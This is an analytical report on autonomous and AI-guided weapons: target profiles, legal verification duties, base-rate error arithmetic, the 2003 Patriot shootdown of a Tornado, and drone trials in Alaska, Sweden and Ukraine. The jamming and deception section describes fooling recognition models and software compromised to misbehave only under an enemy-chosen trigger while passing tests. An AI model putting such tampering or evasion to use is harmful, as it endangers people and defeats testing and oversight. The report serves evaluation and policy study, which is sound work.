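| **Engagement** | Attacks the highest-ranked target | The number of attacks, the time limit and the conditions for aborting |

The user has to express intent through the entries in the right-hand column, because nobody adds to them after launch unless the munition is programmed to request input. Developers also fill in much of that column. The commander probably chooses the area, the hours and the type of radar, but accepts a profile and a minimum score that engineers chose months earlier.

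The software's score reflects how closely a truck resembles the radars in the training examples. A score of 0.8 out of 1 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the truck carries a radar, because that chance also depends on how many similar-looking trucks are in the area.

A higher threshold prevents some wrong attacks but lets more real radars escape. A commander about to send twenty aircraft past the battery might want a low threshold, while one who can delay the flight might prefer a high one, so a threshold fixed at the factory can't suit both.

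### What a target profile leaves out

A commander deciding whether to attack a radar also considers whose it is, what its crew is doing and who is nearby, but the weapon's target profile describes only signals and shapes.

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, but a truck whose crew is standing beside it with raised hands still has the outline of a target, and its radar may still be transmitting.

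An object can also change its function without changing its appearance. A British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation inside has moved out. In the running example, friendly troops might have captured the radar an hour ago and begun using it, but its signal would still match the library of enemy signals.

The radar's profile is the same whether or not there is a house next to it. Engineers could program the munition to abort if its camera detects people within 50 metres of the radar, but that requires a second classifier, which will overlook some people. The classifier would also have to distinguish the radar's crew from farmers, or the munition would rarely attack a radar with its crew present.

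### What "selecting" a target means in law

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the word "select", but governments have never agreed on what it includes. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that selection is a gradual narrowing rather than a single choice. In NATO's procedure, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and staffs collect candidates and discard those that fail checks on intelligence, law or military value. Just before the attack, somebody confirms that the object ahead is the one on the list.

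A weapon could in principle perform this whole targeting sequence, but Sari considers that unrealistic for now, since even headquarters with far more computing power than a weapon have automated only separate parts of it. At the other extreme, a missile that an operator fires at a particular radar may use its sensor to improve its aim, but it does not select the target. The weapons of most interest lie between these extremes. People choose a category of target, such as enemy air-defence radars, and the weapon finds targets in that category.

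Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how much this middle group varies. The Harpy matches radar emissions against a stored library, like the munition in the running example, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. Those emissions both define the target category and confirm the target, so the software has little to interpret. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognizes targets with a camera and learned visual features. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search for air-defence vehicles and artillery whose positions are unknown. It would then classify vehicles by appearance, rank them and track one until impact. Appearance is only a proxy for what makes a vehicle a lawful target. If the software also adjusted its own profiles as it learned, it might change the category that people had approved.

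Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objects they attack are military. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed. A commander can decide before launch that enemy radars are lawful targets. But as Sari points out, someone can know that rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular sensor contact is a launcher or a lorry.

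Sari therefore concludes that a commander can't fulfil the duty of verification by the time they activate the weapon, although the ICRC has suggested that they must. Sari applies the same reasoning to the rule against excessive civilian harm, because nobody can weigh the harm around a radar before knowing which radar the weapon will attack.

Planners could partly address this problem by estimating the harm an attack would cause at the worst spot in the search area. If the attack would be acceptable even there, they wouldn't need to know where the radar will appear. That could work over a desert. But if the area includes the village, the worst spot may be right beside the house, where an attack would probably be unacceptable.

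The UN experts' draft of 5 June 2026 described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It excluded weapons for which personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets". Some delegations feared that a state could avoid the definition by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's proposals. Sari would treat identification as part of selection and ask which tasks people perform and which they leave to the weapon. That question is also more useful for testers, because they can measure how well a weapon performs each task left to it.

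### The same software in two valleys

Civilian lorries don't emit radar pulses, so a munition that detects enemy radars by their pulses has few civilian objects to mistake for them. But if the crews switch off their radars and fold down the antennas, the munition has to search by camera and loses this advantage.

A busy valley contains 5 radar trucks and 200 civilian vehicles of similar shape. The software recognizes 90% of radar trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for them. If the munition examines everything in the valley, it will nominate an average of 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 radar trucks and 200 × 0.02 = 4 civilian vehicles as targets, so about 47% of its nominations will be wrong. In a remote valley with the same 5 radar trucks but only 20 similar civilian vehicles, the average number of wrong nominations falls to 0.4, or about 8% of the total.

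The reliability of a nomination depends on the software and, through what statisticians call a base-rate effect, on how common real targets are among the objects the software examines.

| | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote valley: 5 radars, 20 vehicles** | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| **Busy valley: 5 radars, 200 vehicles** | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| **Busy valley with 1 radar left** | 0.9 | 4 | 82% |
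| **Busy valley, stricter threshold** | 3.5 | 1 | 22% |

The third row shows what may happen when a campaign succeeds. If four of the radars have left or been destroyed, most of what the munition nominates on a new search is civilian, even though the software is unchanged. In the last row, engineers have raised the threshold so that the software recognizes 70% of radar trucks and mistakes only 0.5% of civilian vehicles for them. The munition now makes a quarter as many wrong nominations but misses one more radar.

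A test report could truthfully give the same two figures, 90% and 2%, for both valleys. Planners would also need an estimate of local traffic to work out how likely a nominated vehicle is to be a real target. That calculation assumes that the software makes mistakes at the same rate in both valleys as it did in the tests, which may not be true if the vehicles there look different from those in the tests.

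These percentages can be compared with national legal standards of certainty. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and British guidance gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out speculation. In the busy valley, 53% of the munition's nominations would be correct. If a nomination were the only evidence, that would just meet Norway's standard but would hardly be reasonable certainty. The 92% in the remote valley might meet France's standard.

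Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage of an attack and the danger of a mistake. By that standard, the threshold for attacking should be higher where a mistaken attack would be likely to hit a family. Planners could set a separate threshold for each part of the search area.

### The Tornado that matched a missile's profile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry into the Tornado's loss.

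The Patriot's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying directly at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence.

The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the unit was working without its own voice and data links to battalion headquarters. People launched the missile, so the case is evidence about target profiles and the people who rely on them, rather than about a weapon that attacks by itself.

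The Patriot's profile covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a descending Tornado fit it. The board of inquiry thought the profile's criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply was also a criterion. Coalition aircraft used two forms of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board believed that poor communications might have contributed. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

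The Tornado's IFF also had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, which might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

The Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Without full communications, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

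Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and the object met the computer's criteria, yet nobody in the coalition wanted to shoot down a Tornado. The system worked as its developers had specified but did not do what its users intended.

A missing reply was such weak evidence partly because of base rates. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery and 1% have a failed transponder, while the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile. Then ten of the eleven objects that fail to reply are friendly. The Patriot also used the flight profile, but its profile for anti-radiation missiles was so broad that it did little to distinguish the silent aircraft from the missile.

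Most of the changes in the published summary concern aircraft and coordination. The board recommended research into IFF failures and closer cooperation over airspace between planners and operations staff. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out these recommendations. The British couldn't change an American system's criteria, so the board proposed giving US investigators its full report and having British liaison officers follow up on American actions. The summary doesn't record whether the US Army narrowed the profile.

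### A drone that ranked its own targets

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. Amir (2026) described the trial that September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, an article for the technology site TechRadar. According to the article's headline, the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

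*Без втручання людей* (2026), a summary of the article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that people defined the mission, set its parameters and launched the drone. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never took over. The software came from Scaleout and the drone, ALMA, from BAE Systems. According to the summary, BAE's press release about the three-day demonstration did not mention the strike.

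*Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a presentation by the developer, Scaleout, lists BAE Systems Bofors and FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, under its use cases. A Scaleout engineering article describes a test at −18 °C in Karlskoga, where BAE held its demonstration. A small computer on the drone ran image-recognition models, and the target types included a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar. The article names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, so it may describe a flight other than the demonstration.

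The strike shows that a small drone can carry out the steps from detection to attack using its onboard computer, but it is much weaker evidence that the drone would choose targets as its user would. An engineering vehicle may be the best target for a commander who wants to stop an enemy crossing a river, but a poor one for a commander trying to open an air corridor. Somebody had to turn one such preference into a ranking before take-off. To test the drone's choices, evaluators could ask several commanders to rank the same objects for different missions and compare their rankings with the drone's. They would also need to put civilian vehicles on the range to see whether the drone attacks them by mistake.

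### What is known about the Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel found that Turkey had supplied Kargu-2 loitering munitions to forces allied with the government in Tripoli. It also wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked convoys and retreating troops of their opponent, Khalifa Haftar.

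The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out any given attack. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. The passage describes this capability but doesn't identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* notes that the report gives no details of any deaths. The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis, social media commentary and other material.

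Even the usual date for the use of the Kargu-2, which Sari and others give as March 2020, is doubtful. The Tripoli government announced its offensive on 27 March, but the panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date the panel identified the weapon.

*Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, from Shephard Media, reports that STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu, denies the drone can strike autonomously. But according to The Independent, STM has described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "select" meant something less than choosing whom to attack.

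The report is therefore evidence that a weapon with a reported autonomous mode was in Libya, but it doesn't show that anyone used that mode, much less how often the weapon chose targets correctly. Choosing correctly would have mattered a great deal in this setting, because soldiers may lawfully attack a retreating enemy but not one who has surrendered.

Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of New York Times reporting, describes a more recent case, in which a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. This physical evidence comes from only one side in the war. The drone was apparently trying to reach a petrol station when it hit a wall, and the debris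 killed the civilians. If so, they died because the drone failed to reach its target, and the case is weak evidence of how well the software chose that target.

### A fair comparison with people

People also attack the wrong targets, as the American research on civilian casualties in Afghanistan showed. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives a first-hand example. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been in a firefight for twenty hours in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

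All the information was consistent, but the sources may not have been independent. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to take a moving figure for an enemy. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. The essay argues that ground combat requires judgments about intent and context that software can't make, but that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

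The loss of the Tornado weakens the last part of that argument. The aircraft was lost at about 18,000 feet, in airspace with published routes and heights. There were friendly aircraft in that sky that resembled the threat and had faulty equipment, even if it may have contained few objects overall. The argument is stronger for targets on the ground, where a profile of a rifle or a truck captures less of what a soldier needs to know.

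A single human mistake can't show that a machine would have done better, just as a single successful drone strike can't show that the drone would choose well elsewhere. A fair trial should give munitions and pilots the same unplanned radars and the same time to decide. The scenes should include civilian vehicles in the proportions expected in battle, and many cases in which the right decision is to hold fire. Pilots should be able to question headquarters in the trial if they could in a real mission.

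Evaluators would also have to consider missed radars and wrong attacks together. Suppose pilots searching the busy valley find 70% of the radar trucks and mistake 1% of the civilian vehicles for radars. On average, they would attack 3.5 radar trucks and 2 civilian vehicles. At its original threshold, the munition nominates 4 civilian vehicles, so the pilots look safer, but it also finds one more radar than they do. At the stricter threshold, it finds 70% of the radars, as the pilots do, and nominates only 1 civilian vehicle. The munition now looks safer, although only its threshold has changed.

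These invented figures don't include how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly attacking a full bus is more serious than wrongly attacking an empty lorry, and either a pilot or a munition could make either mistake. The trial should also include a third group, operators who receive the munition's nominations and its warnings about conflicting evidence but make the decision themselves. Ramos favours this arrangement, and comparing only pilots and munitions wouldn't test it.

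## Whether performance survives jamming, decoys and deception

Fog, snow and darkness make a weapon's sensors less reliable, but they occur regardless of how well the weapon handles them. An enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and creates them where failure helps the enemy most.

An average success rate is much less useful when an enemy can choose where a weapon fails. Suppose a radar-hunting munition succeeds in 95% of flights with satellite navigation and 20% without it. If satellite signals failed by chance in one flight out of ten, the munition would succeed about 88% of the time, and planners could rely on that figure. But an enemy who learns of the weakness will jam the signals around the radars most worth protecting, and the munition will succeed only 20% of the time there. The Pentagon's directive allows for this by requiring tests against "adaptive adversaries".

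The enemy can't jam everything, because jamming also disrupts the side that does it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones. The munition's real success rate would therefore be between 20% and 88%, depending on how many jammers the enemy has and where it puts them.

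### What each kind of interference breaks

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. A jammed receiver can usually detect that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, and the weapon may accept a wrong position without detecting a fault. Both jamming and spoofing break the "fix" and "engage" steps of the kill chain, because the munition no longer has an accurate position relative to the target.

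Position errors also undermine the limits that planners set. If the munition's estimate of its position is wrong by two kilometres, it can search fields outside its assigned area while its estimate places it inside. A rule against attacking within 300 metres of any building on its map would fail in the same way.

Jamming can also cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator, as can hills and the curve of the earth. Losing the link mainly disrupts the "target" and "assess" steps, since the operator can no longer approve or cancel an attack or see what it did. CSIS describes Russia using portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200–300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators to disrupt links over much wider areas.

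Decoys and camouflage break the chain earlier, at "find" and "fix", by giving sensors false targets or hiding real ones. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and imitation artillery, which confuse recognition software and human operators. CSIS also says AI software detects decoys that deceive the human eye, but it gives no error rates to show whether people or software mistake decoys for real targets more often.

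An enemy can also change an object's appearance to fool image-recognition software. The software learns statistical patterns, some of which mean nothing to a person. Someone who knows which patterns a model relies on can make it mislabel an object that a soldier would still recognize in the same picture. If the software overlooks a radar, the chain fails at "find", and if it labels a lorry as a radar, the chain fails at "target". CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, jamming, poor visibility and built-up areas among the main obstacles to target recognition in Ukraine. It does not list alterations aimed at a particular model, perhaps because cheaper methods still work.

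An enemy who has captured the weapon can design such an alteration more easily. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and described its electronics in an intelligence report.

Compromised software could break any step in targeting in every munition that runs the same version. If the harmful change activates only under a condition the enemy has chosen, the munition can pass all its tests. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software, and one widely used targeting module requires a PIN before each mission. These measures make captured drones harder to copy or reuse, but they protect less against someone who tampers with a component before the company installs it. Frequent updates also give attackers more chances to compromise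 the software.

### The Alaska trial of June 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, tested attack drones against jamming for four days in late June 2025. It used the Yukon Training Area in Alaska, the only site where the organizers could get permission to fly the drones while soldiers jammed them. Elsewhere, the jamming might have disrupted civilian aircraft and telephones.

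The attack drones belonged to a project called Artemis. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025), the project was meant to produce affordable one-way drones that could fly 50 to 300 kilometres or more and keep working without satellite navigation or a reliable communications link.

Two American companies brought Artemis prototypes. AeroVironment's drone launched from a rail and had a navigation system that didn't depend on satellites. Dragoon, an Arizona start-up, brought a drone that takes off vertically. Both drones were supposed to fly without an operator, recognize a target they had been trained on and crash into it. A third company, Neros, was testing a radio on the Archer, a small quadcopter that a person flies. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine like conditions for drone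 testing* (2025) reports that most of the five companies taking part had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that soldiers from the Army's 11th Airborne Division set up six tall jammers on a mountaintop, which had hardly any effect on the drones' control links. Much of the equipment was more than 20 years old and dated from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it couldn't keep up with modern radios that change frequency. The Archer hovered about three metres above the soldiers' heads, switching frequency whenever they tried to jam it.

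By the end of the second day, the organizers had moved the focus from control links to satellite navigation, which the old equipment could disrupt better. The soldiers also worked out which devices suited which situations. By the fourth day they were jamming more effectively and had particular success with a suitcase-sized box called a Magpie.

AeroVironment's drone hit a target with GPS, but never after the soldiers had jammed the GPS signal. One of the company's drones crashed into a hillside and narrowly missed the soldiers with the jammers. Dragoon had trouble with its engine and then with navigation, and one of its drones flew past the target, hit the ground and burned. On the last day, a Dragoon drone recognized an M113 armoured personnel carrier and dived into it. Stockman writes that the hit counted as a success, although the M113 wasn't the intended target.

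That hit matters more than the crashes for the question of intent. The drone struck a kind of object it had learned to recognize, which is roughly what its developers had built it to do, but by the user's standard the engagement was unintended. The generous scoring made sense for a prototype that had struggled to hit anything, but in an acceptance test it would hide the most important error.

The trial shows less about jamming itself. Trent Emeneker, who managed the project, told Defense News that it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs, and some failures had nothing to do with either. Both drones came closer to their targets by the end. Their poor results against old jammers are still discouraging, because a modern enemy would have better jammers. For the same reason, the Archer's success doesn't show that its radio would withstand jamming at the front,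 although Neros has an office in Ukraine and supplies drones there. The old jammers were typical of American tests, most of which used old threat systems, according to a 2021 National Academies report cited by C4ISRNET.

Two Ukrainian manufacturers, each paired with an American software company, tested their Artemis drones in Ukraine instead. One of the software companies, Auterion, later announced that government evaluators had approved its drone after flights with and without GPS. Later that year, the Army division trained again with the Defense Innovation Unit in Alaska, where soldiers practised locating drones and their operators from radio signals (Roth, 2025, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*). The Pentagon's small-drone competition has since become harder. *Gauntlet Phase II* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) describes continuous electronic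 warfare in the second round. A Ukrainian company played the enemy, according to *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026).

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use terminal guidance as a partial solution to lost communications. A pilot flies the drone by video until the target comes into view, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. Software then steers the drone into the marked object, even if the radio link fails. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the object and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the object's outline.

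If the pilot marks a tank from a kilometre away, the drone can cross the 200–300 metres around a portable jammer without a radio link. The New York Times describes such an attack near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary piloted drones sent against a warehouse. Another crew then used a Bumblebee, which lost its link during the dive, continued by itself and hit the building. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside.

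BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* calls jamming impossible against drones that guide themselves over the last few hundred metres. That is fair for the radio link once the pilot has marked a target. Until then, the pilot needs video, which the larger jammers can cut much earlier in the flight. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the commander of a Ukrainian crew said that the HX-2, an AI-guided drone from the German company Helsing, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones.

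Marking the target from farther away helps against jammers but leaves more time for the situation to change. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, increased the range of its module from 400 to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot marks a truck from 2,000 metres, a family could walk up to the truck before the drone arrives, and the pilot couldn't stop the attack.

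Terminal guidance has spread quickly. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 terminal guidance modules by the end of 2025. According to Trench Art, short-range quadcopters received the technology on a large scale that year, and medium-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Almost all of this use has been semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the target and the software only follows it.

### Hit rates with and without it

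The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from CSIS's interviews, which Steckler also cites. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) adds preliminary data from one brigade that used The Fourth Law's module. The figure for the Bumblebee comes from a sales pamphlet, as DroneXL's *Eric Schmidt AI drones hit 70 kill rate Ukraine* (2026) notes.

Helsing's drones have a more varied record. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarizes a German newspaper's report on a Ukrainian document about the HX-2 in combat. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) gives results from an exercise in Lithuania. A Ukrainian sergeant gave DW a figure for the older, simpler HF-1.

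| Weapon and setting | Share that hit | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| **Small drones without autonomous navigation** | 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS |
| **The same, with highly skilled pilots** | 30–50% | Interviews by CSIS |
| **Small drones with autonomous navigation** | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |
| **One brigade, before and after adding a module** | 20%, then 80% | Preliminary data from the brigade |
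| **Bumblebee** | Over 70% | The maker's pamphlet |
| **HF-1 near Pokrovsk** | Over 50% | The unit that flies it |
| **HX-2 in Ukraine** | 5 of 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry |
| **HX-2 in Lithuania, 2026** | 15 of 17 (88%) | US Army exercise |

Terminal guidance very probably helps, since sources with different interests all report large gains or high success rates. The size of the gain is less certain and depends on the pilot. A skilled pilot's success rate would only about double, from 30–50% to 70–80%. CSIS also notes that a hit often means landing within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank but perhaps not where its armour is weak.

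The rates may also have different denominators. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming stops 40 before the pilots can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is 75% per marked target but 45% per launch. Few of the published figures are labelled as one or the other.

The two counts for the HX-2 are more precise, but they don't isolate the effect of jamming. According to the Ukrainian document, the misses were mainly due to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports, citing a German military presentation, that the drones tested in Ukraine lacked some of the promised AI functions. People familiar with those trials said jamming had cut the link to operators.

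Helsing disputes much of this. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), it called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", and it told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. The sample is indeed very small. Five hits in 14 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65% for the true hit rate.

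The exercise in Lithuania took place later, and the drone may have improved by then. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that its camera software tracked targets under electronic warfare conditions, so the 88% reflects at least some interference. But safety rules limit jamming in an exercise, and the Russian army has every reason to use the strongest interference it can.

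No figure in the table measures how often a drone hit the wrong object. The M113 in Alaska would have raised the hit rate.

### Fixed targets and unplanned ones

For a fixed target, the main danger is that the weapon never reaches it. Suppose the weapon loses satellite signals 30 kilometres from the known radar site, and its position estimate then drifts by 2% of the distance it flies. It arrives 600 metres off course. If it can search only 250 metres to either side, it misses the radar.

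Planners can prepare for jamming because they know the route. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones work out where they are by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Their flight plans often contain more than 1,000 waypoints, according to CSIS, and the drones have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages.

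False targets matter less in these attacks. The Russians can't easily hide an oil refinery, and analysts have time to compare several sources before choosing where to aim. A mobile radar is harder to target because its crew can leave a decoy at the known site after the last reconnaissance flight.

A munition searching a valley for an unplanned target may still find it if the munition is 600 metres off course, though it may also stray outside its limits. It is much more exposed to decoys than a munition sent to a pre-planned target, because nobody has checked the object it finds. In the earlier remote valley example, the munition nominated 4.5 radar trucks and 0.4 civilian vehicles on average. If the enemy adds ten decoys and the software accepts 80% of them, the munition also nominates eight decoys, and the share of wrong nominations rises from 8% to 65%.

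Most of those mistakes would only waste munitions, but an enemy could put a decoy beside the house in the village to provoke the kind of accident Senator Gallego asked about.

Losing the link is also more harmful when the target is unplanned, because people at the village can't judge the object at all, while at the known site they only lose the chance to cancel an attack they have already approved. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) believes that the Hornet, a drone used by Ukrainian units, can select its own target in Russian-held territory even without a connection. If so, it can keep attacking when jamming would stop a piloted drone, but a decoy then has to fool only the software. The HX-2 crew told DW that their drone's software can find targets but can't detect whether one has already been destroyed.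 Without a pilot's confirmation, the drone might therefore use its warhead on a wreck.

### Do people and extra sensors do better?

Countermeasures also defeat human-guided weapons. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which summarizes a Reuters report, notes that jamming has crashed thousands of piloted drones. The American company Skydio had to redesign its reconnaissance drone after Russian jammers cut the links of an older model that used fixed frequencies. In both cases a person was in control until jamming broke the connection, so a rule requiring a person to guide every drone by radio would leave many of them useless.

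This reply is weaker against deception, because a pilot with a working link can ask why a radar is standing unguarded in an open field, while the munition compares only signals and shapes. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. NORDA's software followed a moving car for half an hour in a demonstration, but in daylight, over open fields and with no other traffic. Where a fibre-optic cable can reach, forces can also avoid radio jamming while keeping a human pilot in control.

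Adding sensors makes some kinds of deception harder. Skydio's newer drone has a thermal camera that can help show whether a vehicle was recently used or is abandoned, which an ordinary photograph may not reveal. If a decoy fools the ordinary camera 80% of the time and the thermal camera 30% of the time, and the two err independently, it fools both 24% of the time. An enemy who designs decoys to fool both cameras will make the cameras fail together more often.

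Backup systems also have weaknesses. AeroVironment's drone in Alaska had navigation designed to work without satellites, but it hit no targets after soldiers blocked its GPS. During an HX-2 mission that DW observed, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew abandoned it.

Designers also have to decide what the munition does when its sensors disagree. If it attacks when either sensor reports a radar, a decoy has to fool only one of them. Requiring both to report a radar makes decoys less effective, but the enemy can then protect a real radar by blinding one sensor. Even without interference, two independent sensors that each recognize 90% of radars would both recognize only 81%. The stricter rule therefore protects the house in the village better, but makes it more likely that the battery will still be working when the aircraft arrive.

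## How far test results predict behaviour in battle

Trials can measure how often a munition works despite a particular jammer or decoy. Commanders need to know how often it will work in the next battle, so somebody has to judge how closely that battle will resemble the trials. Running more trials makes the measurement more precise without increasing that resemblance.

### What a run of successes proves

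If a munition fails in a fraction p of its attacks, and each attack is independent of the others, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A munition that fails one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in ten.

When a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure, testers usually rule out any failure rate p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

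| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Reliability shown |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 25.9% | 74% |
| **29** | 9.8% | 90% |
| **100** | 3.0% | 97% |
| **299** | 1.0% | 99% |
| **2,995** | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. ifeng's *美军沙漠演习暴露AI装备脆弱* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the price of the LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone, as $10,000 to $55,000. Crashing 2,995 of them would cost about $30 million to $165 million. Testers who only want to know which object a drone would attack can avoid most of that cost by stopping it before impact.

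A test that allows no failures also rejects many good weapons. A munition that is 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one that is 99.9% reliable still fails the test about a quarter of the time. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim of 99% reliability.

Test results also have to include every attempt at the test. A munition that is only 90% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing a 29-trial test. If its developer runs the whole test 20 times without improving the munition, it has about a 62% chance of passing at least once.

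Finally, a trial counts only if the munition could have made the mistake that testers are looking for. If it completes 299 flights without attacking a civilian vehicle but encounters one on only 40 of them, the upper bound on wrong attacks is about 7% per encounter, rather than the 1% that 299 encounters would give. More flights over an empty range would not lower that bound.

### What the formula assumes

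The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly the munition 23 times at each of 13 sites, with the same truck parked in the same place each time. If the site alone determines whether the software recognizes the truck, these 299 flights amount to only 13 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 21%. The bound for real trials probably lies between 1% and 21%, depending on how similar the results at each site are. For a radar that may appear anywhere, testing in many places is therefore more useful than flying many times in a few.

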